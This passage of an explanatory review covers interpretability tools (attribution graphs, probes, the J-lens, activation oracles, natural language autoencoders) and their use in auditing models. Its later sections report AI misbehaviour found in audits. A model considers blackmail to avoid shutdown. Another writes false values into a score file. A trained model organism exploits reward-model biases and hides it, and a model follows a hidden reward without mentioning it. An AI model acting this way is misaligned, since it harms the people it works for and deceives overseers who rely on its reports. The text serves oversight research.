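One reason tracing fails is error nodes, which feed into other nodes but which nobody can interpret or trace to a source. In one test, a user scrambled the letters of a request for password-searching software to get past the model's safeguards, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%.

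Because attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also includes the information that attention moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this to a feature for text that follows "(B)", which was active on the correct answer, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Further investigation found features that seem to respond to correct options, and interventions showed that these were crucial. In the triangle example, a graph might show that the figure 32 moved from the false line to the answer, but not why the model attended to that line instead of adding up the sides.

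The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default in its conversations with users, and familiar names switch them off. If a model invents a fact about someone it barely recognises, it may do so because these features were off, which an ordinary graph does not show. Researchers can find such features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

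Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across pairs of features, the predicted influence of one on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first (1 would mean identical rankings). They then made the same change to the corrected replacement model and to the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a short link in a graph is more reliable than a long chain.

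### Scoring a circuit

Researchers who propose a circuit for a whole task, rather than for one prompt, usually test it by disabling everything else. If m is a measure of performance, such as the difference in logits between the right answer and a wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness score is:

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(everything ablated)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

A score of 1 means the circuit alone performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component disabled. This measure is narrower than the faithfulness of an explanation, because a circuit could match the model's performance even if the researchers had misunderstood what its parts do.

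The score also depends on how the researchers disable the other components. Suppose the full model prefers 30 to 32 by 4 logits. If the researchers set the other components to their averages over many prompts, the margin might be 2.4 with the circuit and 0 without it, for a score of 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.6. If they instead copy those components' activations from the run with the false line, the margin might be 2.6 with the same circuit and −3 without it, for a score of 5.6 ÷ 7 = 0.8. The run with the false line still contains the information that the question is about a perimeter, but averaging erases it, so the circuit has to recover it.

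In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that published faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to apparently minor choices, such as whether to ablate components or the connections between them. They concluded that the ablation method partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. A score therefore means little unless researchers report the method with it.

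*MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, standardises the test by comparing circuit-finding methods on the same tasks and models and combining faithfulness scores over circuits of many sizes. This makes the methods easier to compare but does not establish that the chosen ablation is the right one. The simplified diagrams in the addition and cosine cases have no faithfulness score. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether such diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a mathematics problem.

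### Using graphs to check reasoning steps

Reading graphs by hand is slow. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program could use them to detect wrong steps in a CoT. They replaced the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and drew a graph for each step. From each graph they calculated measures such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and the density of connections. They then trained a classifier on labelled examples to learn which values went with errors.

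The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Graph-based check | Best alternative | False alarms when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37.1% |
| School word problems | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.6% |

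The graphs contain information about errors, but not enough for a practical checker. In the logic task, only 0.2% of the steps were wrong. In 1,000 steps, a check set to catch 95% of the errors would flag nearly 800 correct steps and about two wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues also say their method takes too much computation for routine use.

The signs of an error differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0% on the word problems, and one trained on logic scored 44.4%, below chance. Training on all three tasks largely solved this problem. The shape of the graph mattered less than the title suggests. Removing the measures of shape lowered the arithmetic score only to 90.9%, while removing the measures of feature activity and influence lowered it to 88.3%.

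In one case, the graph led researchers to a repair. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found 14, but then multiplied it by 7 too early and answered 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the researchers traced it to an unusually active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplying. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature. These repairs are good evidence about what caused the two errors, but they do not show that the classifier's signals generally cause mistakes.

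The method also tests whether a step is correct, not whether it describes what the model did. If the model copied the correct total for the triangle from the prompt instead of doing the addition, the step "5 + 12 + 13 = 30" would still count as correct.

### The dispute over SAEs

Critics of SAEs have questioned how well they describe a model and whether they are useful. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the activations at a single layer with those rebuilt by one of the best SAEs usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The loss could be worse for a circuit, which needs features at many layers. Leo Gao and Neel Nanda broadly agreed with the criticism, but Gao wanted researchers to also judge SAEs by how well people can explain their features.

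In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes on raw activations detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes on SAE features, especially for kinds of request absent from the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on more than 100 datasets, including cases with few examples or wrong labels, where SAEs might be expected to help. Probes on SAE features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods brought no consistent improvement.

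Peng and colleagues replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that SAEs add little when a researcher already knows what to look for and can train a probe for it, but that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. This is a good defence of SAEs for explanation, where the cause of an output is often unknown. It doesn't answer Bushnaq's objection, because concepts missing from the SAE's dictionary remain hidden. The practical tests also provide little evidence about attribution graphs, which use transcoders to trace a computation rather than to classify text.

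### Back to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether models need separate dictionaries. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early research. He mainly blames flaws in the model's design and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He presents his wider claim, that neural networks are "already clean", as a working hypothesis.

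In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons in language models add to the residual stream, whereas earlier work mostly studied what makes them active. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

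This figure covers only what a neuron adds at one moment, so a neuron could still contribute one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. A circuit made of neurons may therefore be too large to follow even if its parts are readable.

The number of neurons is a problem in other work too. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), another Goodfire study, describes neurons as "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the study measured sparsity in only one model. Keeping only the most active 7.8% of the tested neurons for each token raised that model's prediction error by just 2.9%. When inneratom-ai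 allowed the same rise in 23 open models, they often needed a much larger share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold.

Neurons have the advantage of belonging to the model itself, so a graph made of them needs no replacement for the feed-forward blocks. Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that their method could use neurons, although transcoders did substantially better in their tests. Results for practical safety work are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

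Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has moved away from its long-term aim of fully breaking models down into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team will focus on uses in safety work over the next 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misconduct that a model does not put into words. One reason this work is urgent is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

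## What can probes and lenses read from a model's activations?

An attribution graph takes a lot of work and explains a single token. Probes and lenses have the narrower aim of finding what information an activation holds. They need little more than one matrix multiplication per layer, so researchers can apply them to every token of a long CoT and compare the results with what the model writes.

### How a linear probe works

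Suppose researchers want a probe that detects whether a model will answer yes or no. They run the model on several hundred questions, save the activation h at the same point each time, and label it with the answer the model went on to give. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b:

p(yes) = σ(w · h + b)

The product w · h is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its weight, and σ maps that sum to a number between 0 and 1. A simpler version sets w to the average activation for yes minus the average for no. If those averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then w is (2, 0), and the probe uses only the first number.

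If a probe does well on new questions, the activation contains information about the answer. Later layers may not use that information, because the probe learns any pattern that predicts the label.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to test whether a model's activations already contain its answer before it writes any reasoning. They gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no question and took the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. The probe score is the AUROC for distinguishing questions the model later answers "yes" from those it answers "no".

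| Question | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Probe score before CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 99.9% |
| Is the social behaviour acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Is the statement about sport plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 87.8% |

The probe did worst on logic, where the CoT helps most. It scored only 69% to 78% on logic for the other four models, as expected if the models work out those answers in the CoT.

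Even when a probe predicts a model's answer well, changing the CoT can change the answer. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses and replaced the CoT with dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, this changed at most 20% of the answers. But it changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers about sport, which the probe had predicted well. When they inserted a misleading CoT instead, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, which the probes had predicted almost perfectly. The early activation seems to encode a leaning that the CoT can still change.

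To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, the researchers added it to the model's activations as it wrote:

steered activation = activation + α × w

Here α sets the strength of the push and whether it goes towards yes or no. Pushing towards the wrong answer often changed the answer, more often than an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to w. The random pushes still changed up to about half the answers, probably because a badly disrupted model answers at random.

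The steered CoTs went wrong in two main ways. Some contained an invented premise that supported the new answer, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others kept the true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Cox and colleagues take the second kind as a sign that the model can reach its answer without relying on the written reasoning. But they also steered the model at the tokens where it states its answer, and they acknowledge that this may have changed the answer directly. Steering may also have produced the invented premises by changing what the model recalled about Messi, in which case the CoT accurately reflects what the model recalled.

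The experiment also never altered the activation at the colon, where the probe had found the answer. It is therefore good evidence that the direction can control both the answer and the text, but weaker evidence that the early answer shaped the text in normal runs. On the one reasoning model they tried, the researchers could partly predict the answer but had little success in changing it.

### Reasoning theatre

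*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer at points throughout its CoT, using two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The first method uses a probe. The second cuts the CoT short and forces the model to answer. In the third, another language model, the monitor, reads the text so far and either predicts the answer or replies that the text does not yet point to one. If the first two methods find the answer well before the monitor does, the model has an answer that its text does not disclose. The paper calls this performative reasoning.

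Ordinary linear probes did barely better than chance, probably because no single token reliably holds the answer at every point in a long text. So the researchers used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far and classify the weighted combination.

Performativity here is how much faster, on average, the probe's accuracy rises over the CoT than the monitor's. A value near 0 means the two rise at about the same rate.

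| Model | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On easy questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer can be read from its activations long before it appears in the chain of thought, while on hard questions the two happen at about the same time. This difference between easy and hard questions is much smaller for GPT-OSS, so its chain of thought may lag behind its activations even on hard questions. Smaller models in the DeepSeek family had a shorter lag on the general knowledge questions, which are harder for them.

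In one case, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". From the first step, the probe assigned more than 90% probability to the model's eventual answer, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another case, a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% for an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer.

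The Python case is a reason to be careful with the word "performative". Checking the options is useful even when the model already leans towards one, because that first leaning may be wrong. But on easy questions, checking rarely changes much. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on general knowledge questions and kept 97% of the model's original performance.

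Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the rest. This is a weaker pattern than their claim that such remarks occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows a large shift. A single "wait" in a CoT is also a poor guide to when the model's answer changed. On general knowledge, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe, whereas GPT-OSS's remarks tended to come before one.

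### From activations to words

A probe finds only the property that researchers trained it to find. A lens instead turns an activation into a ranked list of words, so nobody has to guess the concept in advance. The simplest is the logit lens, which treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it came from the end:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The norm function rescales the activation, W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens works fairly well in late layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream. In earlier layers, a concept may lie along a different direction than in the final layer, and the resulting list of tokens is often nonsense.

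The tuned lens corrects for this by training a map for each layer to match the model's final prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training makes the lens skip the intermediate steps. On a question where the unstated intermediate step was Mars and the answer was red, the lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the network.

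The same study, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Its correction comes from the model's own derivatives:

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t)]

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

The derivative is a matrix called a Jacobian. It measures how much each number in the final-layer activation at position t′ changes when a number in the activation at layer ℓ and position t changes very slightly. E is the average over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and about 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Because the average includes later positions, the lens picks up words the model might say later as well as the next one.

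Averaging over passages separates a concept from its use in one prompt. Suppose moving an activation slightly towards "spider" raises the score of "8" by 3 in only one of ten passages, which is about counting legs, and raises the score of "spider" by 1 in six of the ten. The averages are 0.3 for "8" and 0.6 for "spider", so "spider" ranks higher. The result is a list of the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output.

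When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. To check this order without the lens, the researchers patched in the average activation for a different intermediate value. Each patch changed the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown the original value.

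### Swapping one concept for another

The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. To test whether "spider" leads to the answer 8, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the activation pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", and exchanged the two strengths:

patched = h + V(c′ − c)

V contains the two directions, c contains their original strengths, and c′ contains the same strengths swapped. If "spider" has strength 5 and "ant" has 0, the swap gives "spider" 0 and "ant" 5, and leaves the rest of the activation the same. After the swap, the model answered 6.

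They repeated the test on 50 questions with one hidden step. The answer that matched the swapped-in concept became the model's top choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This counts against the possibility that the direction for "spider" worked only because it overlaps with the one for "8".

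A concept's direction also worked across different questions, though less reliably. The researchers swapped the direction for one country, month, animal or number with that for another in 16 kinds of question, such as those about a country's capital or language. The answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed most often when the lens had barely detected the original concept.

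### A small part of the activation

At any point, only a few J-lens directions are strongly active. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of vectors that can be written as a sum of a few such directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of its variance, and the share varies by layer.

This small part has a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. For 90 questions with a hidden step, the researchers built an ordinary probe for that step from average activations, then split the probe's direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part made up roughly 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it alone changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers prevented the remainder from acting through the J-space, the 28% fell to 6%. Most of what the probe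 had picked up therefore had little effect on the answer.

The J-lens can also show a concept that the model is not using. When Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. After researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations, the model named French as the language and gave Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A reader can't distinguish these cases from the lens alone, so it still takes an intervention to show that a listed concept causes the model's behaviour.

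Some information appears in the lens only when a task explicitly requires it. A model must track line length to break lines at a regular width, yet the lens showed no numbers while Sonnet 4.5 was doing this. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed its reply.

### Which abilities need the J-space

The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly. They removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers, but kept the directions for words that the model was about to say.

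Even with the heaviest suppression, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice general knowledge, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, judging sentiment and judging grammar. It fell well below the unmodified Haiku 4.5 on decoding ciphers, completing analogies, summarising, open trivia questions, reasoning with a hidden step, translation and writing sonnets. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space handles flexible reasoning and that automatic processing bypasses it, but they cannot yet predict whether a new task will depend on it.

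The most direct comparison with CoT comes from school mathematics problems, where suppressing the J-space hurt the model much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. This supports the view that written steps can serve as working memory. General knowledge questions seem to need neither written steps nor the J-space. This fits the finding that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is most performative on such questions, although the two studies used different models.

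### Unstated concepts in safety audits

Gurnee and colleagues then used the J-lens during safety tests, including the email-assistant blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues also studied. As Sonnet 4.5 processed the emails about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal". When the model reached the news of the shutdown, the lens showed "threat" and "survival". The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

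The researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words. The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. The intervention may also have worked partly by changing what the model wrote in its CoT. Removing the direction for "test" makes the model less likely to write that word, and a CoT that never mentions a test can lead to a different decision.

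In another audit, a tester gave Opus 4.5 invented search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its reply without saying why. As the model read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so it had probably taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to plant instructions or false information in its input. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it wrote the false values.

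These words do not always indicate a motive. In another case, Opus 4.6 silently corrected a faulty tool's output, and "hiding" appeared in the lens before the output arrived. The researchers trace the word to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private. An auditor who didn't know about those instructions could easily have read the word as a sign of a plan to deceive.

Model organisms allow a firmer check because researchers know what behaviour they trained into these models. One had learned to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score its answers, and to conceal this. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of its replies, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". The lens showed neither word in a comparison model without this training, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model. But such training may leave unusually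 strong traces, so the result may not apply to faults that arise by accident.

### What the lens misses

The J-lens can only show concepts whose names are single tokens. Blackmail appears as "black", leaving the reader to guess the rest. For words of more than one token, the researchers built a variant from the average activation just before the model would output the word. They could use it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but, like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

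A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question, a fact or a mistake. Other methods produce full sentences, but they need more resources and carry more risk of confabulation. The J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the lens fails to read those layers or whether the layers hold nothing the model could put into words. Some lists from later layers make no sense either, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

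In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) doubt that 25 active directions amount to 25 separate thoughts, because many of the words describe the same thing. Later tests by Gurnee and colleagues support this doubt. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at once across all the layers examined, and only one or two in a single layer. Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, see close parallels with the human mind but urge caution. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

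For the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. His team reproduced several of the findings while averaging over only 25 passages. They also noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that at first looks like prose. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model worse at recognising the context, though Nanda calls this result preliminary.

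Nanda finds the evidence from swapping hidden steps convincing, and thinks the lens is good for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour. He thinks it is less useful for confirming them, because it will miss some concepts and show others that are not there. He would like someone to measure its false positive rate.

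## Can another model put activations into words accurately?

In the triangle example, a J-lens list with "32", "total" and "prompt" would fit both a model that copied the total from the prompt and one that noticed the total was wrong. A full sentence could distinguish the two. Several methods therefore use a second language model, called a verbalizer, to turn activations into ordinary text. This text is easier to read than a word list or an attribution graph, but like a CoT, it comes from a language model and can be fluent and wrong.

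### From borrowed prompts to activation oracles

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, usually need no training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. A researcher takes the target model's activation at the last token of its input and inserts it into the verbalizer, often a copy of the target model, as it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The verbalizer then completes the sentence as if it had computed that activation itself. Bhan and colleagues decoded activations in a similar way in their NeuroFaith test.

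LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The training data come from conversations in which an instruction reveals something about what follows. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The verbalizer receives activations from the conversation, is asked how the assistant engages the user, and learns to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

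Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. Besides questions about instructions, they include yes-or-no classification and predicting the text just before or after an activation. An activation oracle is a verbalizer with this broader training, which can answer free-form questions about activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, give the rule for inserting an activation h from the target model:

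new r = r + ‖r‖ × h ÷ ‖h‖

Here r is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder token, and ‖r‖ is its length. The rule keeps only the direction of h and sets its length to ‖r‖, so the oracle receives numbers of a size it can handle.

In one test, models give hints about a secret word without naming it, and the oracle has to identify the word from the models' activations. According to MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, the best oracles matched or beat earlier white-box methods on all four of the study's main tasks and ranked first among all methods on three.

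### A description that has to rebuild the activation

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, can be trained without them. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

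Both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in place of one token, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. Training minimises the error:

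loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description, AR(z) is the rebuilt activation and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ E‖h − h̄‖²

The FVE is calculated by dividing the NLA's loss by the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄, and subtracting the result from 1. If the loss is 0.15 and that error is 0.5, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0.

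Before training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token. Training therefore begins with a summarisation task. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text cut off at a random point and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the target model's activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. This warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Because Opus 4.5 sees only the text, the verbalizer also learns Opus 4.5's guesses about what the target is doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and may introduce biases.

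The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and each receives a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖². If four descriptions receive −0.3, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, their average is −0.2, so training makes the −0.1 description more likely and the −0.3 description less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. This stage raises the FVE to 0.6–0.8.

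The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, or the verbalizer could copy out the input. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

### Testing the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. If the models had been using unusual word choices as a code, the changes should have destroyed it. Shortening the descriptions to a few sentences lowered the FVE much more, but shortening also removes ordinary information. They also found that SAE features generally supported the descriptions, though this is a loose test because the descriptions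 are often more specific than the features.

For a causal test, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference:

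Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

steered activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Only about half the attempts succeeded, and some produced odd text such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

In a second experiment, the researchers edited a word that would not appear in the answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the model's instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions of its activations and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than after random steering. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the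 prompt, and the experiment appears not to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

The NLA also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt's only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and hardly ever any other. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" first language. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

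In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think the model registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. Anthropic has since used NLAs in audits, including to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so.

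### False details inside true themes

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are confident statements that are false or have no basis in the activation. One description of the couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which did not appear in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a reader can catch such errors by checking the original text, but that claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify.

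Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to extract the checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text Opus was processing. Claims about a passage's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text. For example, the NLA's description of a passage on Korean historical records included a specific chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that was not in the passage.

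Claims that recurred across descriptions of each of a text's last ten tokens were more likely to be true. The reconstructor gives a weaker signal of truth. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. This difference should also have led the verbalizer to drop false claims during training, yet the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

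In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs on three open models and found that claims without support in the text became more common as the reconstruction improved. In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. For example, one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was about his real name, but gave several names, all wrong.

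These percentages are not comparable with the flat rate for the Claude models, because the models and judges differ. Lek and colleagues also count a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it, which could include a correct statement about the model's predictions. In their NLAs, the share of unsupported claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points during reinforcement learning, so most of these claims must already have been present after the warm start.

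They trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but right and left average to zero, which is also the reconstructor's best guess without the description. The reward therefore gives the verbalizer no credit for this true and useful information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be pointing either right or up, "horizontal" helps the reconstructor choose right.

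| Model | NLA | Questions about the text answered from the description | Claims without support | Writing faults per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's release | 79.4% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lek and colleagues, standard reward | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Anthropic's release | 84.7% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Lek and colleagues, standard reward | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
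| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |

A description full of unsupported claims can therefore still contain enough information to answer most questions about the text. Flow-NLA's descriptions keep that information and contain fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims are still unsupported.

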